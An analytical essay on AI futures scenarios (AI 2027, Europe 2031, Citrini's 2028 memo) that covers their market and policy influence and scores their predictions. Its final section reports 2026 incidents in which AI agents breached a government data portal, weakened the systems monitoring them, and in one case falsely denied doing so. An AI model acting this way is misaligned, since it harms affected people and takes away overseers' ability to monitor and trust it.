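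In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo founded, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario showing what it wanted governments to do. In it, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. Even in this slower future, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group recommends an agreement among all the major powers, with companies in several countries developing AI slowly. The group would have had little reason to publish this if it wanted a race, but its intentions don't show how officials had read the earlier scenario.

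### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The firm wrote it with Alap Shah of Lotus Technology Management as a memo to investors dated June 2028. OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the preface, which calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and says its only purpose is to model a possibility that few people have explored. Citrini and Shah hoped to leave readers better prepared for unlikely but very bad outcomes.

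In its memo, Citrini asked what would happen to the economy if AI succeeded, at a time when investors mostly feared that it would disappoint. In the scenario, AI agents replace large numbers of office workers, who then spend less. The agents also make it easy to do without companies that act as middlemen. For example, cheap software lets dozens of new delivery apps compete with DoorDash, the largest online food delivery company in the United States, and they pass 90–95% of the delivery fee to the driver. By June 2028, according to the summary in Baseline Crypto's *Is the global intelligence crisis a crypto opportunity?*, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen 38% from its peak. The memo ends by returning to February 2026, when there is still time to prepare.

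Five days earlier, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had set out three scenarios in a speech on the same subject, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026). The table compares them with the memo.

| Scenario | Progress and use of AI | Jobs | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barr: gradual adoption | AI spreads like earlier technologies, perhaps a bit faster | Some unemployment at first, but many workers retrain | Strong growth and rising real wages |
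| Barr: rapid growth | AI improves exponentially and companies adopt it extremely fast | Layoffs soar, and many people become "essentially unemployable" | A "jobless boom" |
| Barr: stalled growth | Data, electricity or capital runs short | Less danger to workers | Modest gains, with a risk of financial stress |
| Citrini's memo | AI agents replace office workers and middlemen | Unemployment of 10.2% | Spending and share prices collapse |

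Barr's speech was an example of scenario planning. He used the scenarios to work out what a central bank might face, and he told his audience how the evidence compared with each. Citrini's memo gave its readers no such guide to how likely its scenario was. Barr said research so far was most consistent with gradual adoption but did not rule out the other scenarios. In December 2025 only 17% of American businesses reported using AI, and AI had not yet had a substantial effect on total employment. But young people starting out in exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, were already doing worse than their peers in other fields.

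Citrini's memo and Barr's rapid scenario involve similar job losses but opposite results for the economy. In Barr's scenario, output grows faster than ever and the problem is how to share it. In the memo, workers who lose their incomes stop spending, which hurts other businesses and leads to more losses.

The economist Paul Krugman rejects Citrini's version in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He accepts that AI could wipe out an industry quickly, as streaming did to video rental shops, but he knows of no case where this kind of disruption caused a general crisis. He argues that if AI makes companies more productive, prices fall, and people can spend what they save on other things.

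Suppose AI shifts $100 billion of income from office workers, who spend 90% of it, to shareholders, who spend 40%. Spending falls from $90 billion to $40 billion. The memo's spiral can begin if nothing replaces the missing $50 billion, but Krugman expects cheaper goods to free up money for spending elsewhere. He allows one exception, which is that people and companies that lose income while deeply in debt may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. Citrini seems to have had something like this in mind, since Askwho Casts AI lists a section called "The Daisy Chain of Correlated Bets", but Krugman sees no evidence that the losers would be so indebted.

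### Did the memo move share prices?

On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 800 points, or less than 2%. Krugman thinks the memo may have played a role. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests the fall may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The memo received more than 22 million views on the social network X, according to Baseline Crypto.

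This looks like a natural experiment, in which an event outside researchers' control lets them compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The timing helps, because the memo came out when the stock market was closed and Monday was investors' first chance to trade on it. But Monday was also their first chance to react to everything else that had happened over the weekend, and there were several other reasons to sell:

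- The Supreme Court had just ruled most of President Trump's main tariffs illegal, and he had responded with steep new ones.
- The European Union had suspended consideration of its trade deal with the United States.
- Investors were worried that Trump might attack Iran.
- AI had already set off several waves of selling over the previous year, for example over cheaper Chinese competition and fears of a bubble, so some AI-related shares might have fallen that week without the memo.

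A fall in the whole market can't separate the memo from these causes. A better test would use the companies that the memo names. Researchers would first remove the part of each company's fall that they would expect from the market's movement that day:

unexplained change = actual change − (usual sensitivity × market change)

Suppose a delivery company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. If they fall 7% on a day when the market falls 1.5%, the market's fall accounts for 1.8 percentage points of the drop and leaves 5.2 unexplained. Researchers would make the same calculation for similar companies that the memo does not mention. If the named companies fell much further than the others, tariffs and Iran would be poor explanations for the difference, because they should affect both groups.

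Even this comparison could mislead. Citrini chose companies it thought AI would hurt, so other worrying news about AI, such as a new product for office work, might lower the same share prices. Trading records could help show whether the selling began at the opening or only after another announcement. A quick recovery would also be hard to interpret, because it could reflect either investors deciding the memo was wrong or later good news.

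A price move also doesn't show what investors believed. Someone who thinks the memo is nonsense may still sell because they expect it to frighten other investors, so the memo could cause a fall without convincing many readers.

Barr's speech had described soaring layoffs and start-ups that displace established firms, so the general idea was available to investors five days earlier, from a far more authoritative source. If the memo did cause selling, its vividness may have been the reason, since it contained no new facts. It also named companies such as DoorDash, which gave traders specific shares to sell, whereas Barr's reference to "firms that are unable to adapt" did not.

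Professional investors paid attention to the memo. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities issued a rebuttal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports the firm's argument that the real "Global Intelligence Crisis" was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. The rebuttal is evidence of attention rather than belief, because a firm might publish one out of fear that others will believe the memo, or because its clients have been asking about it.

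### Krugman's comparison with *The War of the Worlds*

Krugman compares the reaction to the memo with the reaction to Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast on the night of 30 October 1938 in the form of news bulletins about an invasion from Mars. According to Krugman, thousands of Americans panicked, "packing churches, fleeing their homes, and jamming switchboards".

Historians have since concluded that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow wrote in 2013 that a ratings company happened to telephone about 5,000 households that evening. Only 2% said they were listening to Welles's play or something like it, and none called it a news broadcast. Newspapers had a motive to portray radio as irresponsible because they had lost advertising to it.

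The best-known evidence for the panic comes from a 1940 study by the psychologist Hadley Cantril. He estimated that six million people heard the play, that 28% of them took it for news, and that 70% of those were frightened or disturbed:

6,000,000 × 0.28 × 0.70 ≈ 1.2 million

Pooley and Socolow objected that the survey behind these percentages took place six weeks after the broadcast, when newspapers had already run sensational headlines about how listeners supposedly reacted. A listener could also be disturbed without running into the street. Another historian, A. Brad Schwartz, read nearly 2,000 letters that listeners sent to Welles and to the government. He found people who had been truly frightened, but very few who had fled.

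Krugman's comparison therefore works better as a warning about how journalists explain events than as an example of fiction causing mass panic. In 1938 reporters collected striking anecdotes and treated them as typical of the country. In 2026 they had a verifiable fall in prices and a famous story from the day before. Krugman himself says it is hard to know why markets move on a given day.

The audiences also made different mistakes, if the investors made one at all. In 1938, listeners who tuned in late could believe that an invasion was under way, and some thought the invaders were Germans. The memo that investors read in February 2026 was dated June 2028, so nobody could have mistaken it for a record of real events. Investors had to judge whether the story might come true, which is an ordinary part of their work.

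Krugman attributes both reactions to existing unease, over the Depression and the approach of war in 1938 and over tariffs and Iran in 2026. This is plausible but hard to test, because a historian could find something people were uneasy about in almost any year. A fair test would also have to include alarming stories that came out when people were equally uneasy and had no effect.

### *Europe 2031* and the shutdown of Claude Fable

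*Europe 2031* appeared on 11 June 2026. It follows Caroline, a European Commission official who can't persuade her superiors to take AI seriously, and a friend who gets rich from a Silicon Valley start-up. In 2027, criminals use a powerful free model to attack European organisations that have switched to weaker European AI systems. Two years later the United States rations access to its best AI by country, and most of Europe has its share of American computing power cut in half. American AI companies buy failing European carmakers and turn their plants into robot factories. In 2031 Washington demands control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are essential for making advanced chips. By then Europe can only submit to the United States, turn to China or decline alone.

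Daan Juijn, Alex Petropoulos and six other researchers, think-tank staff and investors wrote the scenario, mostly in their free time. In their explanation of the project, *Europe 2031* (2026), they name *AI 2027* as a major inspiration and thank several of its authors. They also thank Tom Chivers, who turned a "dry scenario" into a novella. They say that their scenario, unlike *AI 2027*, is not meant as a prediction, and that they hope to push Europe into action. Juijn told Science|Business that they wanted to reach people emotionally and "wake up the European continent" (*Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*).

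They describe the group as deliberately diverse, with academics, investors and policy specialists. But a co-author recalls in dadalogue, a post in *Europe 2031*, discovering after a few meetings that "we view the world in much the same way". People with different jobs may notice different problems, as the European study of stories about the news suggested, but they are less likely to challenge an assumption they all share.

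The authors say they received no money from the AI industry. The Arq Foundation, where Juijn and Petropoulos work, paid for things such as the website and translation. Arq began as part of the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the five AI scenarios that include "Plateau". The centre's announcement, *CFG’s Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, describes the separation. Neither the announcement nor the authors' statement names Arq's funders, so readers can't tell whether any funder would gain from the policies in *Europe 2031*. Some contributors have invested in European AI companies, though the authors say they have no profit motive. Their advice doesn't obviously favour those investments, because they doubt Europe can still compete in large language models.

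On 12 June, the day after publication, Anthropic shut off its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the US government had ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using the models, and that the company cut off every customer to comply. A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Some accounts say the shutdown came two or three days after publication, but the dates are one day apart.

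AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) notes that such restrictions begin only in 2029 in the scenario. The coincidence made *Europe 2031* look prescient, whatever its record on other points, and must have brought it readers. It also makes the scenario's influence much harder to measure, because from its second day, every European official who worried about losing access to American AI had a real order to worry about as well as the scenario.

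### Readers in Brussels and the call for data centres

Two weeks later, *Europe 2031* was being widely discussed in Brussels technology circles, according to *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026). Gizmodo, citing the Guardian, reported that members of the European Parliament had read it and that it had informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany.

One member, Nicolás Casares from Spain, said he believed that "some of the parts they mentioned can happen", as quoted in ARY News' *Europe’s viral doomsday scenario explained* (2026), but he thought the authors were "increasing – a bit – the alarms in order to call our attention". He evidently understood the scenario as an attempt to persuade him and discounted it accordingly. Critics of speculative scenarios usually expect less scepticism than this, although he is only one politician.

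The authors made five recommendations:

- Invest heavily in data centres, energy and chips.
- Form a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan.
- Make it easier for companies to adopt AI, while supporting workers who lose their jobs.
- Build on Europe's strengths in robotics.
- Offer voters a positive vision of AI.

The call for data centres caused the most argument, because the paper proposes that American companies help build them in exchange for guaranteed access to the best AI.

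Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, works out what this would take. The authors want Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing power by 2031, which they expect to mean 55 gigawatts, compared with about 2 gigawatts now. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so running that capacity continuously would use

55 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 480,000 GWh, or 480 TWh

This is more electricity than Germany used in 2024. Frederike objects that the story describes in detail the harm from doing too little but leaves out the harm from doing too much. If AI spreads slowly, or if cheaper models soon catch up with the best ones, Europe could spend billions on capacity it doesn't need and become more dependent on three American companies.

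The plan might also fail to protect Europe. In the story, the United States cuts Europe's access as soon as computing power runs short, and Frederike doubts that any negotiated guarantee would hold in such a shortage. Juijn told Schaefer that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned data centres, but only if they were in Europe. This would give Europe some leverage, since the owners would lose expensive equipment and customers elsewhere. But Europe would lose the same computing power, so the threat is credible only if the Americans need the data centres more than Europe does.

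Other specialists questioned the priorities. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Schaefer that public spending on such partnerships would give "a false sense of security" and that he would rather build on Europe's strengths in chipmaking and specialised models. Risto Uuk, who had helped examine the distraction hypothesis, objected that copying the American approach would make AI less safe.

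Uuk's objection points to a deliberate omission in *Europe 2031*. Its authors believe there is a serious chance that AI goes badly wrong, and that in the worst cases this could lead to human extinction, but they left most of that out of the story because they think Europe needs bargaining power before it can reduce any risk. A reader who knows only the story might conclude that Europe's greatest danger is having too little advanced AI. If the story changed which risks its readers prioritize, it may have led them to give less priority to the danger its authors consider gravest.

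Frederike gives the most specific account of the influence of *Europe 2031*, reporting that in closed-door meetings held since the scenario came out, the question "How can Europe achieve sovereignty?" gave way within weeks to the view that "Europe needs proprietary frontier model access no matter the cost". As a critic, Frederike has little reason to exaggerate how persuasive the scenario was, so this account is more credible than the same claim would be from someone who worked on it. However, people who wanted to discuss *Europe 2031* presumably organised many of these meetings. The Fable order could also have changed the conversation by itself, because it showed Europeans that they could lose access to the best models overnight.

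Frederike also reports that after nearly every meeting someone privately asked to understand the doubts better. This resembles the way doubters stay silent in public during an availability cascade. A few private requests can't show how common such doubts were, but they are a reason not to assume that the mood of a meeting reflected what its participants believed.

### From reading a scenario to acting on it

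Vance's remark that he read *AI 2027* is stronger evidence of its influence than its million readers, because many of them may have stopped after a few paragraphs, while Vance definitely encountered its ideas. But a politician can quote a story that supports what he already thinks, and no public evidence shows that Vance changed a decision because of it. The fall in share prices shows that investors acted that Monday, but nobody can say how many of them sold because of a memo.

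EU legislation offers the best chance of a clearer answer. A week before *Europe 2031* appeared, the European Commission proposed a law to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, so that target didn't come from the scenario. According to Frederike, the proposal doesn't specify what kind of capacity it means. Two of the scenario's more distinctive ideas are to add computing power specifically for the most advanced models and to make American companies guarantee access to those models in return for building permits. If legislators now add either idea to the law, researchers could check who drafted the amendments, when, and whether the drafts cite *Europe 2031*, the order that shut down Fable, or both.

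## How scenario predictions compare with what happened

A scenario's influence, even on senior officials, does not show how accurate it is. Judging accuracy requires comparing the scenario's claims with later events, which is difficult because few people write scenarios with scoring in mind.

### Turning a story into a score

The scorer begins by extracting the claims that have a date and that an outsider could check. "Excitement about AI grows" is hard to check, while "the best model scores 85% on this test by mid-2025" is easy. Each claim also needs the probability its authors gave it. The Brier score, which the forecasting tournament in the earlier section used to measure accuracy, is then the average over all the claims of

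(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. A claim with a probability of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if true and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if false. Lower scores are better. The tournament's version counts both the event and its failure to happen, so its figures are twice as large.

Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so a useful forecaster has to score lower. Overstating confidence worsens the expected score. A forecaster who has a 70% chance of being right and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% instead raises it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always saying 50%.

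Most stories can't be scored as probability forecasts because their authors give no probability for each event and often don't believe the details. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, explains that the group wrote what it thought most likely on the main points, such as how the government would get involved, but had to fill in many specifics it considered unlikely. Scorers will therefore be too harsh if they treat every sentence as a confident forecast, and too lenient if they excuse every wrong detail. Later events in a story also depend on earlier ones, so one early mistake can make many later claims false or meaningless. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the timelines for *AI 2027*, noticed an "unnerving number of parallels" with real events a year later, but its reviewer admitted having no way to measure how many details were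 right.

When a scenario gives no probabilities, outsiders can supply them. In *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave the scenario's revenue figure for the leading AI company a 70% chance of being right, and gave China nationalising AI research a 9% chance. But a Brier score based on these numbers would measure the traders' judgement, not that of the scenario's authors.

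Without a full list of claims, people tend to remember the hits. Suppose 200 people each write a story with ten claims, and every claim has a 50% chance of coming true. The chance that a given story gets at least eight right is

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

so about 11 of the 200 will look impressive by luck alone. Five years later, readers will be passing those 11 around and will have forgotten the other 189.

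### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described each year from 2022 to 2026. Scott Alexander, his co-author on *AI 2027*, introduced that scenario to readers of Astral Codex Ten with the words "He got it all right", then immediately took them back and listed some errors.

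The fullest grading is *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), in which a reader of the forum LessWrong picked out every meaningful prediction for 2022 to 2024.

| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column adds up the yearly figures. Its sum differs from the grader's own totals, which come to 33 predictions, but the error is too small to matter much. The share of predictions that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when a forecaster looks further ahead.

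This is a good record, but the grading was rough. The grader spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. One of the 35 predictions was only that in 2022 "the hype is building". The grader marked down a prediction that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024, but a commenter replied that this prediction had seemed "completely on the money".

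Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so his predictions also can't be given a Brier score. Leaving out the partly right answers, he had 19 hits and 7 misses. If he had given every claim 70%, he would have scored 0.20. At 90% he would have scored 0.23, and at 100% 0.27, which is worse than saying 50% throughout. We therefore can't tell from these 26 answers whether he was well calibrated or overconfident.

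Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's best predictions were about the technology. He expected companies to stop competing mainly on model size and to have models work longer before answering, in teams he called "bureaucracies", which is close to how AI agents now work. He also expected 2026 to be the year of the AI assistant. His worst miss was predicting that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet until American liberals and conservatives used separate technology. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he thought the effect of propaganda was hard to measure. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024.

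That pattern bears on the dispute over warning stories. Propaganda was the most vivid social harm the essay predicted, and many people feared it in 2021, including some who were sceptical about AI in general. People would tend to overestimate a risk like this because it comes easily to mind. One wrong prediction isn't enough to show that this caused the error, and Kokotajlo also underestimated how many people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, expecting only hundreds of millions.

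For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts since 2018, which are plain statements rather than stories. It graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, so 48% were fully right, compared with 54% of Kokotajlo's. He was forecasting up to three years ahead, which is harder, but the report's forecasts may have been bolder than some of his, such as "the hype is building". Without a common measure of difficulty, the percentages don't show who forecast better, but they do suggest that writing predictions as a story didn't ruin their accuracy.

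### Marking *AI 2027* while it is still running

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the actual pace of AI progress with the pace in their own scenario. On their scale, 1 means progress was exactly on pace and 0.5 means it was half as fast. Their overall figure for the numerical predictions was about 0.65, and they judged most of the other predictions to be on pace.

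The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely around the overall figure. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the authors had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The authors had also imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found a gap of no more than two months.

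The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. A simple average gives 0.75 instead. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data also put the overall figure at about 0.75.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 claims and is run by a Hamburg-based adviser on AI who has no connection with the scenario's authors. AI agents collect the evidence, and he approves each change of status. By April he had marked 14 claims as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. He reports that 51% are confirmed, ahead or on track. That share rises to 87% (27 of 31) if the emerging and untestable claims are left out, while confirmed claims alone make up 26% of the total. A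 supporter could therefore accurately cite 87%, and a critic 26%.

He also noticed that the dangers were arriving before the general abilities that were supposed to produce them. In the scenario, an AI model becomes very good at hacking in early 2027. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before that, while most of the capabilities the scenario predicted were behind schedule.

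Both gradings measure whether events are keeping up with the plot so far. Neither tests the two endings that made *AI 2027* famous.

### How the authors' dates moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) has a table of the authors' past median estimates of when AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks. The medians are the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance that this would happen.

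| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated this as the collapse of an idea on which Washington had based its AI policy. He reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry and felt misled. When the scenario came out, Marcus had called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and said the future would very probably not go as it described.

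Marcus was certainly right that the whole plot was unlikely, but so is any plot that detailed, and the authors agreed. Krishnan's complaint, as Marcus reports it, is stronger against the title than the text, because both authors' medians were already later than 2027 when they published. Newspapers added to the confusion. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with a new forecast in the 2030s. The authors objected to similar articles elsewhere, which exaggerated the change by comparing their old most likely year with a new median. Still, Kokotajlo's median had moved more than two years later in nine months.

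The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead again shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The sharpest change in forecasts came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless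 companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In January, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching that milestone by the end of 2030.

This was a failure of their forecasting as well as a success for the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November a probability below 4%. Scored as a single claim, that is

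(0.04 − 1)² ≈ 0.92

or nearly the worst possible result. METR's estimate has a wide range (it would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one), so the outcome is less clear-cut than a 1 or a 0. A well-calibrated forecaster will also see an occasional 4% event happen. But readers who now take the November dates seriously should remember that the same group had them several years later in January.

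### Changing the date and changing the mechanism

*AI 2027* centers on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Its predicted dates depend on how soon the loop begins and how strong it is. A forecaster can misjudge both and still be right that the loop will occur.

In November 2025 Marcus took a later date as evidence against the entire account, but a later date does not show that the mechanism is wrong. Evidence against the mechanism would be, for example, that companies had handed most of their coding to AI and research went no faster because experiments still took as long to run. METR's estimate suggests the opposite. Marcus also wrote that human-level AI would not arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That date has not passed, but evidence from 2026 has made his certainty much harder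 to justify.

The distinction can also become an excuse, because if a forecaster may postpone a catastrophe whenever it fails to arrive, no evidence will ever count against the prediction. A fair test requires the forecaster to name intermediate signs beforehand. *AI 2027* includes some, such as AI nearly doubling the speed of AI software research by the end of 2026. The later steps, in which AI systems form their own goals and act on them against their developers, need separate signs because faster research does not confirm them.

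A two-year delay changes how soon a government needs a plan, but not necessarily which plan it needs. Krishnan would have good reason to complain if he had supported a policy that made sense only if superhuman AI arrived in 2027. A policy of preparing for a range of dates would still have made sense after both the delay of 2025 and the reversal of 2026.

### *Europe 2031* and the memo from 2028

In *Europe 2031*, the US government limits Europeans' access to advanced AI in 2029. The day after the scenario was published, a real order cut off Claude Fable. The prediction's score depends on its wording. If it gave a 70% probability to limits "by 2029", it scores 0.09. If it gave that probability to limits "in 2029", the 2026 order doesn't count, and it would score 0.49 if no such limits came that year. In the story, Washington rations AI by country, whereas the real shutdown affected everyone,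 including Americans. The scenario was right that Europe could suddenly lose access to American AI, but not about how or when.

One correct early prediction is little evidence that the rest of the story will come true. In the story, Europe loses half of its American computing power in 2029 and the demand for control of ASML comes in 2031, so nobody can check either prediction yet.

The main figures in Citrini's memo, for unemployment and share prices, are for June 2028. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). To match the memo's 10.2%, it would have to rise by 6.2 percentage points in 19 months. That is slightly faster than during the financial crisis, the worst American recession in decades, when it rose by 5 points in the 18 months to October 2009. The scenario therefore looks unlikely, though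 Citrini never claimed it was likely. The memo gives no probability, so in 2028 readers will be able to check whether the scenario happened, but not whether Citrini judged the odds well.

### Thirty years of cyber-doom

Computer security offers a much longer record. Lawson traces imagined cyber-catastrophes back to the early 1990s, when RAND turned "the day after", a phrase from the 1983 television film about nuclear war, into a formal planning method. Later examples included Eligible Receiver, Cyber ShockWave and American Blackout. Officials ran some in secret, and others aired on live television. In the script Lawson describes, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the scenario prompts it to act sooner.

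The catastrophes in these exercises have not happened, though serious attacks have. Hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in December 2015, and the NotPetya attack of 2017 caused roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide, but neither brought a country to a standstill.

How much thirty quiet years can show depends on the probability that people had in mind. If a national cyber-catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding one for thirty years would be

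0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

or 4%, so the record counts heavily against anyone who thought the danger was that high. If the annual chance was 2%, the chance of thirty quiet years would be about 55%, and the record can hardly distinguish that forecaster from one who said the risk was zero. Precautions may also have prevented some attacks.

Lawson argues more broadly that such stories misdirect policy towards whatever suits the people telling them. His history shows that the same story kept returning, but it does not show what governments would have done without it. They might have spent more on routine protection or ignored the subject.

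Both sides gained new evidence in the autumn of 2026. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide, Newsweek reported.

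These attacks make it harder to dismiss AI-assisted hacking as a familiar story. They also support part of Lawson's case. The British agency said the methods were not new, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good ordinary security would stop nearly all of them. An organisation that rehearsed a national blackout but neglected its software updates would have been badly prepared for this autumn. The insiders who spoke to Curi in October predicted a major event within six to twelve months, a period that ends in October 2027. Their prediction would be easier to score if they had said how large an event would count and how confident they were.

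### When the vivid examples are real

For most of the period researchers have studied, the only vivid examples of AI out of control came from fiction. Real ones appeared in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. Days later the company described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. One agent then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

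If a 2027 poll finds that more people fear losing control of AI, some of the increase will come from news, so films and *AI 2027* can't explain all of it. People may be responding to that news reasonably. A scenario could still affect how they understand it, for instance by making a breached data portal look like the start of an AI takeover, and it would be difficult to separate that effect from the effect of the incident itself.

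Experiments can still isolate the effect of a story, because the group shown the story and the comparison group have seen the same headlines. But those headlines have already given both groups frightening examples, so one more story may make less difference than it would have in 2020. Surveys could ask people what first comes to mind when they think about AI, as Brewer and colleagues did in 2020. If people now mentioned the Medicare breach more often than *Terminator*, that would suggest real events had begun to replace fiction as their main source of examples.
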